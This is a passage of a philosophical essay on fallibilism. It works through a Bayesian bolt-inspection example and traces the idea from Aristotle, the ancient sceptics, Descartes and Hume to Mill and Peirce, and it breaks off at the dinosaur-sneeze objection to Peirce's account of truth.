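# Fallibilism: whether rational inquiry can reach ultimate truth or only the best-supported belief

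## What fallibilism claims and what it does not

Fallibilism is the view that the grounds for a belief, however good, do not guarantee that the belief is true. Most fallibilists think we can know things all the same. Infallibilism is the opposing view that to know something is to have grounds that rule out being wrong. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named fallibilism in the nineteenth century, though the idea is much older. Stephen Hetherington reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* that almost all contemporary epistemologists, who study knowledge and good reasons for belief, would call themselves fallibilists, and that the great majority also want to avoid the conclusion that nobody knows anything.

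Fallibilism bears on whether rational inquiry can reach ultimate truth or only the best-supported belief, meaning the belief that the evidence and arguments available at a given time favour over its known rivals. The answer depends on what "reaching ultimate truth" means. It could mean holding true beliefs, being certain of them on grounds that leave no possibility of error, or having a complete and final account of a subject. A person could hold many true beliefs without being certain of any, or be certain of a few things without having anything close to a complete account.

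Fallibilists hold that people can be certain of nothing, or almost nothing, but they can accept that people hold true beliefs. Fallibilism does not rule out a complete account, but it implies that nobody could be certain of having one. Some fallibilists go further. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, attributes to fallibilists the view that natural science cannot reach final and definitive truth on its theoretical questions, above all in theoretical physics, where many accepted beliefs will turn out to be false. That is a prediction about physics and needs separate evidence. Later sections test each of the three readings.

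### Belief, truth and grounds

To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief comes in degrees, which philosophers measure with a number between 0 and 1 called a credence. A belief is true when the facts are as the believer takes them to be, regardless of what anyone thinks. Justification is whatever gives a belief good rational support that bears on its truth, such as strong evidence or a reliable method of forming beliefs. On the usual account, knowledge requires at least a justified true belief, so a false belief is never knowledge, however good the reasons for it.

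Certainty in the sense that matters here is a property of a person's grounds, whereas feeling sure is a state of mind. Hetherington points out that someone may feel no doubt when the evidence leaves plenty of room for it, or feel doubt because they have misread strong evidence.

In a deductive inference, true premises make a false conclusion impossible. For example, if every bolt in a box is steel and this bolt is from the box, then this bolt is steel. In an inductive inference, true premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, as when someone infers that the next bolt from the box will be steel because the first fifty were. The philosopher of science John Norton uses this distinction to argue for fallibilism in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025). A contingent proposition is one that is true or false depending on how the world happens to be. On his empiricist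 view, people can learn whether such a proposition is true only through inductive support from experience. Inductive support always leaves some possibility of falsity, since support that left none would be deductive. Norton concludes that nobody is ever absolutely assured of a contingent truth.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, so a critic would do better to attack the empiricist premise. "I exist" is a contingent proposition, and Descartes thought he could be certain of it by reflection alone. Someone who agrees with him can still be a fallibilist about everything that depends on observation, including all of empirical science.

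Deduction does not easily avoid the problem either, because a deductive conclusion is only as secure as its premises. In Hetherington's example, a man believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The inference is valid, but it gives him no conclusive justification because he has none for the premise.

### Three hundred bolts

Suppose an inspector has to decide whether more than 1% of the bolts in a large batch are defective. She tests 300 chosen at random and finds no defects. How confident should she be that the defect rate is no higher than 1%?

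That depends partly on where she starts. Say that before the test she spreads her credence evenly over all defect rates from 0 to 100%, so that her credence in a rate above 1% is 0.99. Call the true rate *r*. Each bolt then passes with probability 1 − *r*, and 300 bolts in a row pass with probability (1 − *r*)^300. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences on new evidence, and because she started with an even spread, her credence after the test is distributed over the rates in proportion to that number. High rates lose nearly everything: a batch with 5% defects would yield 300 clean bolts about twice in ten million attempts. To find her new credence in a rate above 1%, she adds up what remains above 1% and divides by the total:

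∫ (1 − *r*)^300 d*r* from 0.01 to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1, = 0.99^301 ≈ 0.049

The exponent is 301 because integration raises the power by one. Her credence was 99% before the evidence (her prior) and is about 4.9% after it (her posterior). If she tests 3,000 bolts and all of them pass, her posterior is 0.99^3001, or roughly one in 12.6 trillion. That is still not zero, and more passing bolts will not bring it to zero unless she tests nearly the whole batch, at which point she is no longer extrapolating from a sample. The calculation also assumes that she drew the bolts at random and that her gauge works. A gauge stuck on "pass" would also give 3,000 clean results, and the chance of a stuck gauge is much higher than one in 12.6 trillion.

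Suppose two inspectors at different sites each draw 300 bolts from a batch. The true defect rate is 0.5% in one batch and 1.5% in the other. Neither inspector finds a defective bolt, which happens about 22% of the time with the better batch and about 1% of the time with the worse. Both conclude that the rate is below 1%. They have the same evidence and reason from it in the same way, yet one has a true belief and the other a false one, and neither can tell from her results which she has.

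A belief can be true even if nobody can certify that it is. Norton calls this the opacity of truth and illustrates it with an imaginary Library of Truth, which is empty because it would hold only contingent truths of which we are certain. Many of our beliefs may well be contingent truths, but we have no way of picking them out that does not itself rest on fallible support. Norton does not think this should trouble anyone much in practice, since the support for established science is often so strong that people can and should act as though that support assured them of the truth.

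The idea is about 2,500 years old. Karl Popper, in *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, translates verses in which the Greek poet Xenophanes says that a man who happened to utter the final truth "would himself not know it". Popper concluded that we have no criterion of truth, though with luck we can recognise error. For example, one defective bolt refutes the claim that a batch has no defects, assuming the test was right, while a clean sample can never establish it.

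### An attitude and two theses

"Fallibilism" has several meanings, and arguments about it often go wrong because the parties mean different things by it. Leite, in *Fallibilism*, first describes it as an attitude of being open to the possibility of error in any of one's beliefs and willing to give arguments against them a fair hearing. Someone with this attitude can still treat a question as settled for present inquiry and action. An inspector who ships a batch of bolts, but would recall it if customers reported broken ones, fully has the attitude even if she feels no doubt. According to Leite, almost all contemporary epistemologists endorse fallibilism in this sense.

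Fallibilism is also the thesis that any belief may be wrong, because no belief has conclusive justification. Hetherington distinguishes it from three other claims. It is stronger than the claim that people make mistakes, since someone who is sometimes wrong might be infallible at other times. It is weaker than the claim that all our beliefs are false, which some commentators on science adopt when they reason that a theory is "only a theory" and therefore untrue. It also differs from the claim that a belief is contingently true. Australia might have had no kangaroos, so the belief that it has at least a thousand is only contingently true, but that does not determine how well justified the belief is.

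Norton, in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), distinguishes two sources of error. Some errors come from human frailty, such as poor eyesight, false memories, bad reasoning and prejudice. Others would remain even without these failings. An inspector with perfect senses and flawless logic who tests 300 bolts is still left with her 4.9%, because she has tested only a sample of the batch. Training and better instruments reduce the first kind of error. Only more evidence reduces the second, and in cases like this one it does not eliminate it.

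Necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, are a problem for the definition. If fallible grounds are grounds one could have while the belief was false, then nobody can have fallible grounds for believing that 2 + 2 = 4, because that belief could not be false. Yet people plainly make mistakes in mathematics. Hetherington therefore looks at the way of thinking behind the belief. On his account, grounds are fallible if they reflect a general process that can produce false beliefs, such as repeating what an unreliable teacher said. This handles the ordinary cases, but Leite, discussing related proposals, thinks nobody has yet fully explained what the gap between grounds and truth is when the truth is necessary.

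The last sense of fallibilism, and the most common in current epistemology, is a thesis about knowledge. Leite formulates it as the claim that one can know some propositions even though one could have exactly the same justification if they were false. In his example, most people know who the President is, though their evidence does not strictly exclude the possibility that the President died in the past five minutes. The first inspector, whose batch really does have a 0.5% defect rate, may have knowledge of this kind, provided that a 4.9% chance of error is small enough. Fallibilists and infallibilists have long disputed whether knowledge allows any such chance, and the thesis that any belief may be wrong does not settle the question.

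### Scepticism and relativism

Scepticism about knowledge is the view that nobody knows anything, or next to nothing. One argument for it is that knowledge requires conclusive justification and no belief has conclusive justification, so no belief is knowledge. The argument is valid, and fallibilists accept its second premise, but they reject the first. They think that strong but inconclusive grounds, together with truth, can be enough for knowledge. Accepting that any belief may be wrong therefore leads to scepticism only when combined with infallibilism about knowledge, the view that knowledge requires conclusive justification.

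Norton avoids the argument in another way. Since nobody can check the truth of a contingent proposition apart from the evidence for it, he proposes to drop truth from the definition of scientific knowledge and count as known whatever has strong inductive support from experience. We could then say which results of current science are knowledge, but both inspectors would count as knowing that their defect rate was below 1%, although one of them is wrong. Most epistemologists find this unacceptable, so they keep the truth condition and accept that people cannot always tell which of their beliefs meet it.

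Fallibilism gives no reason to accept the more general scepticism that holds no belief is better supported than any other. A credence of 4.9% and a credence of one in 12.6 trillion both fall short of certainty that the batch is good, but an inspector who treated them alike would be making a bad mistake. It is not always easy to tell fallibilism and scepticism apart, though. Harman (2024), in *Weird Fallibilism*, recounts how the philosophers of science Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos both professed fallibilism, yet Lakatos accused Feyerabend of having become a sceptic.

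Relativism about truth is the view that a claim is true only relative to a person, a culture or a framework. A relativist could say that each inspector's belief is true for her. A fallibilist cannot, because she holds that one of the inspectors has made an error, which means that the inspector's belief fails to match facts that do not depend on the believer. In a 1982 lecture quoted by The Marginalian (2017), Popper described knowledge as a search for objectively true theories and insisted on distinguishing sharply between truth and certainty. He argues in *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* that without the idea of a truth beyond human authority we could not criticize our guesses, since there would be nothing for them to get wrong.

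### Whether fallibilism refutes itself

If every belief may be wrong, so may the belief in fallibilism. Critics often object that the fallibilist must therefore either exempt her own thesis, and contradict it, or admit that it may be false, and give us no reason to accept it.

A fallibilist should accept that fallibilism itself may be false, but this does not show that it is false or that the case for it is weak. "It is certain that nothing is certain" contradicts itself, but a fallibilist need not say that. She can say that fallibilism is very well supported by the logic of induction and by the long record of human error, and that her grounds for it, like her grounds for everything else, do not guarantee that it is true. Demanding more assumes that only certainties are worth asserting, which is the point in dispute.

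A harder version of the objection is that a sensible fallibilist takes each of her beliefs to be true but also expects, given the human record, that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true. Short (2006), in *Fallibilism is Omega-inconsistent*, argues that the appearance of self-contradiction in Peirce's fallibilism is not easy to remove, and compares it to omega-inconsistency in logic. A theory of arithmetic is omega-inconsistent if one can prove in it, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number has a certain property, and also prove that some number lacks it. If such a theory is consistent, no finite set of its theorems yields a contradiction, but the theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Short finds the comparison useful mainly for exposing the limits of formal analyses of belief. It is inexact because a person has only finitely many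 beliefs, so she contradicts herself as soon as she asserts them all together.

Treating belief as a matter of degree removes most of the difficulty. After 300 clean bolts, the inspector's credence that any given untested bolt will pass is 301/302, or 99.7%. Her credence that the next 1,000 will all pass is 301/1,301, or about 23%. She is therefore right to be confident of each bolt and to expect at least one bad one in the thousand. Norton makes the same point with a lottery, in which one should be confident that each ticket will lose and certain that one of them will win. This approach requires giving up the rule that anyone entitled to believe each of several things is entitled to believe all of them at once. That rule looks natural, and losing it is a real drawback for anyone who thinks of belief as all or nothing.

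## From the demand for certainty to degrees of probability: antiquity to Hume

For most of its history, Western philosophy held knowledge to a standard that fallibilists reject. In *Posterior Analytics*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle argued that we know something scientifically when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. We get such knowledge by demonstration, which is a deductive argument from premises that are true, need no proof themselves, are better known than the conclusion and explain it. A geometer who derives from first principles that the angles of any triangle add up to two right angles knows it in this way. Aristotle added that someone with such knowledge must be unshakably convinced of it.

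Aristotle also saw that if we know a premise only once we have demonstrated it, then we must demonstrate its premises too, and so on without end. Some thinkers concluded that there is no scientific knowledge. Others thought that demonstrations could run in a circle, but Aristotle replied that someone who proves A from B and B from A has shown only that if A is true, then A is true. He held that we know first premises without demonstration, by a direct grasp that grows out of perception and experience.

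### Agrippa's problem

Later sceptics turned this difficulty into a general argument against belief. The argument is traditionally credited to Agrippa, an obscure figure of around the first century CE, and survives in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Suppose someone says that the pharmacy closes at six. She knows this, she says, because she read it on the sign on the door, and she trusts the sign because the owner keeps it up to date. If she is asked to justify each further reason, she can keep giving new ones forever and never reach a starting point. She can argue in a circle, saying that she has seen the shop close at six by her watch and that the watch must be right because it reads six when the shop closes. Or she can stop at an assumption, such as that signs on shop doors are generally reliable.

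Sextus thought the third way out, assuming something without proof, was no better than the others, because anyone may assume the opposite with equal right. And if assuming a claim could establish it, she could have assumed at the start that the pharmacy closes at six.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* sets out the argument's premises. If a belief can be justified only with support from other beliefs, then every justified belief belongs to a chain of supporting beliefs. Every such chain is infinite, circular or dependent on an unjustified belief, and none of these can justify anything. So no belief is justified. Philosophers have rejected nearly every premise. Infinitists hold that an endless chain can justify a belief, and coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a system. Foundationalists, historically the largest group, hold that some beliefs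 are justified by something other than a belief, usually an experience such as seeing the sign.

Giving up the demand for certainty does not answer Agrippa. He argues that an arbitrary assumption gives no support at all, which threatens probable beliefs as much as certain ones. A fallibilist has to explain where inconclusive support comes from. Many say that seeing the sign gives some justification for believing that it reads "six", even though eyes can deceive, and that good inductive inferences pass justification on to other beliefs. The sceptic will ask why experience should count for anything if it can mislead. Some foundationalists reply that this is a basic fact with no further explanation, and others point to the reliability of perception, which they can check only by using perception. Neither reply would persuade Sextus, but his argument applies equally to every premise he uses, so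 it gives no reason to prefer his own suspension of judgement either.

### Carneades and Philo

The ancient sceptics also had to explain how someone who doubts everything can act. Carneades (214–129/8 BCE), who headed the Academy, the school Plato had founded in Athens, faced this question well before Sextus wrote. The Academics' main opponents were the Stoics, who held that some impressions are so clear and exact that they could only have come from the object they represent, and that a wise person who accepts only these will never be wrong. The Academics replied that dreams, madness and identical twins can produce false impressions that seem exactly like true ones, so on the Stoics' own principles a wise person should accept nothing. The Stoics answered that nobody could then act, because action requires belief.

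Carneades answered with a graded standard, which Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, reconstructs from Sextus and Cicero. At the lowest grade, an impression is only persuasive. At the next, it also fits with all one's other impressions, and at the highest, it has survived deliberate testing. In one of Carneades' examples, a man in an unlit room sees a coil on the floor, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. When he comes back it has not moved, so he thinks it is a rope. But snakes lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick, and only then accepts that it is not a snake. How far up the scale to go depends on the stakes and the time available. In another example, a wise man boards a ship expecting to arrive, because the voyage is only four miles, the crew is reliable and the weather is good.

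Scholars disagree about whether Carneades meant that a persuasive impression is likely to be true or only that people find it convincing. Obdrzalek defends the first reading against several leading scholars. On the second reading, Carneades explained how a sceptic can act but gave no reason to expect the action to succeed. On either reading, no amount of checking removes every chance of error, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) counts his theory as an early instance of fallibilism.

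Philo of Larissa, who became head of the Academy in 110/9 BCE, extended this to knowledge itself. He seems to have begun as a radical sceptic who withheld all assent, and then to have held that nothing can be known but that it is rational to form provisional opinions on good evidence. Finally, in books he published in Rome in about 88 BCE, he argued that the Stoics had set the standard for knowledge too high. They required an impression to be true, to be properly caused by its object and to be of a kind that could not be false. Philo apparently dropped the third condition. On this view, someone who correctly identifies her brother in good light knows that it is him, even though a perfect double would have looked the same.

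Antiochus, Philo's former student, objected that an impression that could have been false is not knowledge, and infallibilists hold the same view today. Leite names Philo as a forerunner of modern fallibilism, but the evidence is thin. None of Philo's writings survive, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philo of Larissa* (2006), some scholars find only a milder scepticism, or even a form of Platonism, in the Roman books. Still, the fallibilist reading best explains why both his allies and his enemies found the books shocking. Philo probably meant his account to cover everyday and practical knowledge, and doubted that philosophical theories would often qualify.

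### Descartes and the circle

René Descartes tried to meet the old standard in his *Meditations* (1641). He set aside every belief he could find any reason to doubt, to see what remained. The senses sometimes deceive, so he set aside what rests on them. Even the belief that he was sitting by the fire might come from a dream. Finally, he imagined a powerful demon bent on deceiving him, who might mislead him even when he added two and three. The one belief that survived was that he existed, since the demon could not deceive him otherwise.

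To get from there to the rest of knowledge, Descartes proposed that whatever he perceived as clearly and distinctly as his own existence was true. He supported this rule by arguing that a perfect God exists and would not let him go wrong when he used his faculties properly. Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian, objected that this reasoning was circular, because Descartes needed God to guarantee clear and distinct perceptions but relied on such perceptions to prove that God exists. Descartes replied that he needed the guarantee only for proofs he remembered, since nobody can doubt a clear perception while attending to it. But being unable to doubt something does not make it true, and his proof of God's existence also relied on the debatable principle that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents.

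Pierre Gassendi raised a different problem, which is that people who hold opposite opinions, some of whom would die for them, all think they perceive the truth clearly. The rule is therefore useless without a way to tell real clarity from apparent clarity. The Academics had said much the same about the Stoics' self-certifying impressions. Most later philosophers have thought that Descartes was certain of his own existence but failed to recover much else.

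### Moral certainty

Descartes himself allowed a lower standard for ordinary life. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he describes someone who reads a coded letter by guessing that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet. If the result is sensible Latin, the reader will be sure of the solution, although the writer could conceivably have hidden a different message. Descartes calls this moral certainty, using "moral" in the old sense of relating to conduct.

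In England this second-best became the normal standard for factual questions. John Wilkins, a bishop and a founder of the Royal Society, distinguished infallible certainty, which he thought beyond human beings, from the certainty we can have about things that could have been otherwise but leave no reasonable doubt. In 1675 the chemist Robert Boyle explained how probabilities could add up to this second kind of certainty. One witness was not enough to convict a man of murder, but two usually were, because two testimonies that are each only probable can together justify a death sentence. In modern terms, if a single testimony would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 90%, two independent ones would raise it to nearly 99%. If the witnesses have agreed on a story, the second adds almost nothing.

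John Locke drew the general conclusion in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He limited the word "knowledge" to a few things, such as our own existence, mathematics and the presence of objects we are currently perceiving. For nearly everything else we have probability, and we should believe more or less firmly according to our own experience and the testimony of others. In Locke's example, a Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but this one conflicted with all his experience, and he wrongly concluded that the ambassador was lying.

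Nobody in this group said how probable a morally certain belief must be. Jacob Bernoulli, in a book on probability published in 1713, suggested 99% or 99.9% as examples. The bolt inspector would need 687 clean bolts in a row to be 99.9% sure that the defect rate is no higher than 1%.

### Hume on induction

Her calculation takes for granted that the tested bolts are a guide to the untested ones. David Hume asked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what entitles anyone to assume this about nature in general, and his answer runs roughly as follows:

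1. Every inference from what we have observed to what we have not relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for this principle must either be a demonstration or draw on experience.
3. No demonstration can establish it, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature will change its course.
4. No argument from experience can establish it, because every such argument already relies on it.
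5. So no argument establishes the principle, and our inferences about the unobserved do not rest on reasoning.

The fourth step is the circular reasoning that Agrippa described. A person who says that induction will work because it has always worked is using induction to justify induction. Hume thought that we rely on induction out of habit, because after seeing one thing follow another many times, we cannot help expecting it.

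The Australian philosopher David Stove argued in *Its Further Interpretation and Generalization*, a chapter of his 1973 book on Hume, that Hume's premises about induction are enough to establish fallibilism. To conclude that all inductive inferences are unreasonable, Hume also needs the premise that every deductively invalid argument is unreasonable. Stove thought that Hume tacitly relied on this premise and that we should reject it. But Stove's diagnosis does not explain what makes one invalid argument better than another. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper tried to do without induction altogether, and mathematicians have proved theorems about when learning from experience succeeds.

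Hume went on reasoning from experience and gave a rule for doing it well. In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) he wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". A hundred experiences on one side and fifty on the other justify only a hesitant expectation, but a hundred against one justify considerable confidence. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican (2018) reconstructs the measure Hume seems to have had in mind: the favourable cases minus the unfavourable ones, divided by the total. This gives 0.33 (50/150) in the first case and 0.98 (99/101) in the second, on a scale where 1 is full confidence, 0 is no view either way and −1 is full disbelief.

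The formula gives three clean bolts out of three the same score, 1, as 3,000 out of 3,000. Hume knew that a longer run of experience should count for more, but the formula on its own does not capture this. Someone who follows the rule can also be misled by the evidence they happen to have. Hume discussed a prince who, much like Locke's king, refused to believe reports of frost. Hume judged that the prince had reasoned correctly, though the reports were true.

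### Whether self-doubt wears belief away

The *Treatise* contains a second and more destructive argument. Hume observed that the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people who apply them make mistakes. In Millican's example, someone has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. She has got 95% of such equations right, so she should be 95% confident and willing to pay $50 to insure against the loss. This first correction is sound, but Hume added that her estimate of her own reliability may also be mistaken, which requires a further reduction in confidence, and so may her estimate of that estimate. If the reductions continue forever, he thought, none of the original confidence will remain. He concluded that we keep our beliefs only because human nature prevents us from following the reasoning through.

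The reply, which Millican traces to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and the twentieth-century philosopher D. G. C. MacNabb, is that doubting an estimate need not lower it. Say that she puts her reliability at 90%, but thinks that the true figure might equally well be 85% or 95%. Her confidence in the answer should be the average:

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90

The second doubt leaves the fair price of the insurance at $100. If she is also unsure whether the possible error is five points or ten, in either direction, the average is still 90%.

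This works because the errors are symmetrical, but errors often are not. An estimate of 99% can be ten points too high but cannot be ten points too low. If there is an even chance that it should have been 89%, the average falls to 94%. Hume was therefore right that people who are nearly certain should often lower their confidence when they reflect on their record, but wrong to think that repeated reductions must end at nothing. Suppose that a judgement at any level has a 95% chance of being right if her assessment of it is sound, and a 50% chance if not. One level of doubt leaves her 95% confident, two leave her 92.75% confident, three about 91.7%, and infinitely many about 90.9%. Repeatedly multiplying 0.95 by itself does approach zero, but it ignores the chance that she solved the equation correctly despite misjudging her own reliability.

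Millican thinks that the reply about averages leaves Hume's argument incomplete without refuting it, and that the real mistake is to suppose that reason obliges us to keep checking our estimates of our own reliability. Someone who solves an equation has a reason to check her confidence in the answer, because she has a record with equations. To check that estimate in turn, she would need information about how well she has judged her reliability in the past, and she hardly ever has such information for any further checks. Millican acknowledges that most recent writers on the argument defend it at least in part. Hume left it out of the *Enquiry*, and Millican thinks he did so because he saw the flaw once he tried to apply the argument to particular examples.

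## Peirce names fallibilism and defines truth by the end of inquiry, 1859 to 1914

Hume's wise man proportions his belief to the evidence he has, but other people may control what evidence reaches him. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody is entitled to control opinion in this way. Someone who suppresses an opinion because he thinks it false may be mistaken, and he decides the question for everyone else. Mill therefore wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He thought that suppressing a false opinion also does harm, because people understand a truth better when they have seen it challenged.

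Mill noticed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible in general, yet hardly anyone admits that a belief they feel sure of might be wrong. Those who distrust their own judgement rely on their party, church or class instead. But the same accidents that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

Mill then considered an objection. Governments raise taxes and go to war on opinions that may be wrong, and nobody concludes that they should do nothing, so a government that bans a doctrine it sincerely thinks dangerous seems to be acting on its best judgement too. Mill replied that we are entitled to act on a belief only because others have been free to refute it and have failed. A bolt inspector who ships a batch after a clean test acts on a fallible belief. If she also forbids customers to report broken bolts, she won't find out if the test was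 wrong, and the lack of complaints is no longer evidence that the bolts are sound.

A censor may say only that a doctrine is probably false, and would do so much damage that he cannot take the chance. Mill answered that the harmfulness of a doctrine is as open to dispute as its truth. This reply is better than the slogan about infallibility. It shows that the censor needs free discussion to justify his estimate of the harm, but not that he thinks himself infallible. Mill's claim that matters for fallibilism is that confidence in a belief should depend on the criticism it has survived. He said that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Physicists kept questioning it, and in the twentieth century they found that it fails at very high speeds.

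### From doubt to settled belief

Charles Sanders Peirce earned his living in chemistry and in geodesy, the measurement of the Earth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*. His theory of inquiry begins with psychology. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he described belief as a habit that prepares us to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, and doubt as an uneasy state that we try to escape. He defined inquiry as the struggle to get from doubt to belief, and concluded that its sole object is to settle opinion. He argued that we may think we want a true opinion as well, but anyone who firmly believes something already takes it to be true, and is satisfied whether it is or not.

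Peirce drew two conclusions against Descartes. First, there is no point in starting an inquiry by pretending to doubt everything, because putting a proposition in the form of a question does not make anyone doubt it. Second, the premises of a proof only need to be free from actual doubt, not impossible to doubt. Agrippa would have called such premises mere assumptions. Peirce's view explains why people may reasonably stop giving reasons, but it does not show that the beliefs they stop at are true.

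Peirce then compared four ways of settling opinion:

- **Tenacity** means holding on to whatever one already believes and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade.
- **Authority** means that an institution teaches approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of others and punishes dissent.
- **The a priori method** means believing what seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, while Kepler preferred a scheme based on the regular solids.
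- **Science** means letting something that our thinking cannot affect determine our beliefs.

Peirce argued that the first three methods are unstable. People who rely on tenacity meet others who disagree, and eventually realize that the others' opinions may be as good as their own. No authority can regulate every opinion, and some of its subjects will notice that other countries and ages have believed differently. The a priori method makes inquiry a matter of taste, which changes over time. In each case, people begin to doubt their belief when they see that something unrelated to the facts caused it.

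The scientific method assumes that real things exist independently of our opinions, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the same conclusion. In *The Fixation of Belief* Peirce admitted that science cannot prove this assumption without circularity, but he gave four reasons for accepting it. Using the method does not lead people to doubt it, as using other methods of settling belief does. Anyone troubled by two conflicting claims already supposes that there is something that makes a claim right or wrong. Everybody uses the method on many questions. It has also been extremely successful at settling opinion.

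Peirce's argument for science is weaker than it looks if settling opinion is the only goal. He said that he could not object to a man who goes through life successfully avoiding everything that might change his mind, and that authority has kept whole societies in agreement for centuries. His final argument is that we want our opinions to agree with the facts, and only the scientific method gives us reason to expect that they will. This is a good reason to prefer science, but it treats truth as a goal in its own right.

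### Why Peirce thought nothing was certain

Peirce made his fullest case for fallibilism in *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, written in about 1897. He argued that in all reasoning about matters of fact, we judge a whole collection by a sample. We can therefore never be certain of our conclusions, because the rest of the collection may be quite unlike the sample. We can never be exact either, because a finite sample can yield only certain values. In a sample of 300 bolts, the proportion of defects could be 0.33% or 0.67%, but not 0.5%, even if that is the true rate. And we can never establish that a rule has no exceptions. Even if we knew that the ratio of calves without seven legs to all calves was exactly one to one, there could still be a few seven-legged calves in an endless series of generations.

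Peirce considered whether some other source could provide the certainty that reasoning does not. We could trust a revelation only if we had reasons to think it genuine, and people make mistakes in passing it on, as when a printed Bible left the "not" out of one of the commandments. Supposedly self-evident truths have often turned out to be false. Direct experience cannot be wrong, but only because it contains no assertion, and by the time we describe it we are relying on memory.

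Peirce did not extend fallibilism to arithmetic in the same way. He said that "twice two is four" is a statement about a system of numbers that people created. Even so, he asked his audience whether they would bet their whole fortune on it against one cent, given that a hypnotist might be deceiving them. For someone with a million dollars, the odds are 100 million to one, so the bet is bad if the chance of such a delusion is higher than one in 100 million. He thought we should not bet on any truth of science at odds above about a trillion to one. The inspector who tested 3,000 bolts calculated odds of 12.6 trillion to one, which Peirce would have thought too high because, for example, the gauge might have been stuck.

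Peirce also appealed to chance. *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* acknowledges that observers have confirmed the laws of mechanics with great precision, but adds that no observation could show that they hold exactly, because particles might swerve from them by amounts too small to detect. If they do, a claim to know exact laws is false as well as unproved. Peirce thought the variety of nature was positive evidence of such swerving. Laws produce like results from like circumstances, he argued, so they could not have created diversity. This does not show that particles swerve, because a determinist can say that the universe began in a varied state and has followed exact laws ever since. Quantum physics later gave physicists better reasons to take chance seriously, though they still disagree about whether it is fundamental.

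Peirce also drew from fallibilism the rule that one must never block the way of inquiry. The rule forbids declaring any question closed. It also forbids explaining a single odd observation as mere chance, because that ends the search for a cause. Peirce often cited the French philosopher Auguste Comte as someone who broke the rule, because Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something nobody could ever discover. Soon afterwards scientists began to determine it with the spectroscope.

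Peirce did not mean fallibilism to discourage belief. *C. S. Peirce and G. M. Searle* (Nubiola, 2008) quotes his remark that his philosophy grew from "a contrite fallibilism", together with great confidence that knowledge is real and a strong wish to discover things. The paper also describes an 1895 letter to George Searle, a former colleague who had become a Catholic priest, in which Peirce objected to a book Searle had written. Peirce argued that no conceivable evidence could support the absolute infallibility of the Pope, but he did not object to "practical" infallibility, meaning that people should act on a judgement without reservation. In 1902 he wrote that even the multiplication table was not absolutely infallible, but that many propositions were practically so. He included the dictates of conscience, which is an odd example because consciences disagree. Like Mill, he thought that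 people can act on a belief without claiming that it could not be wrong.

### The opinion fated to be agreed on

If no present belief is certain, it is unclear what the scientific method is supposed to lead to. Peirce's answer in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) relies on a rule that we clarify any idea by asking what practical effects we expect if it applies to something. For example, if a table is hard, we expect it not to give way when we put lunch on it. He used this rule to define truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

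His example is the speed of light. One astronomer calculates it from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists measure it on Earth by the methods of Armand Fizeau and Léon Foucault. Their first results differ, but as each improves his method the results approach a single value, which none of them chose or could change by argument. Fizeau's figure of 1849 was about 5% too high, and Foucault's of 1862 was less than 1% too low.

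Peirce defined truth by what inquiry would conclude if carried far enough, not by majority opinion. He allowed that human perversity might keep everyone believing something false for as long as the human race exists. The belief would still be false, because enough inquiry would have overturned it, and another species might do so after we were gone. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, stresses that "end" here means aim rather than finish. Bertrand Russell mocked Peirce by pointing out that the last man on Earth would be too busy keeping warm and finding food to have especially wise opinions, but Peirce's definition does not depend on what people happen to believe last.

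Peirce thus held that any current belief may be wrong, even though inquiry would eventually converge on the truth. He thought many of our beliefs are probably already the ones that further inquiry would confirm, but we cannot be sure which, because any finite number of people may agree and still be mistaken. He compared the progress of science to the calculation of π. The value 3.14159 is wrong by less than three millionths, and more decimal places make the error smaller, but no decimal anyone writes down is exactly right.

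### How often did the dinosaur sneeze?

Suppose a certain dinosaur sneezed 4,112 times in its life and left no evidence of the number, so nobody will ever find out. If truth is what inquirers would eventually agree on, and they would never agree on this, then it seems not to be true that the dinosaur sneezed 4,112 times. The same goes for every other number, so the dinosaur did not sneeze any particular number of times, which is absurd. Peirce raised this problem himself, and later critics have illustrated it with Winston Churchill's sneezes and the number of cakes on a tray at a party long ago.

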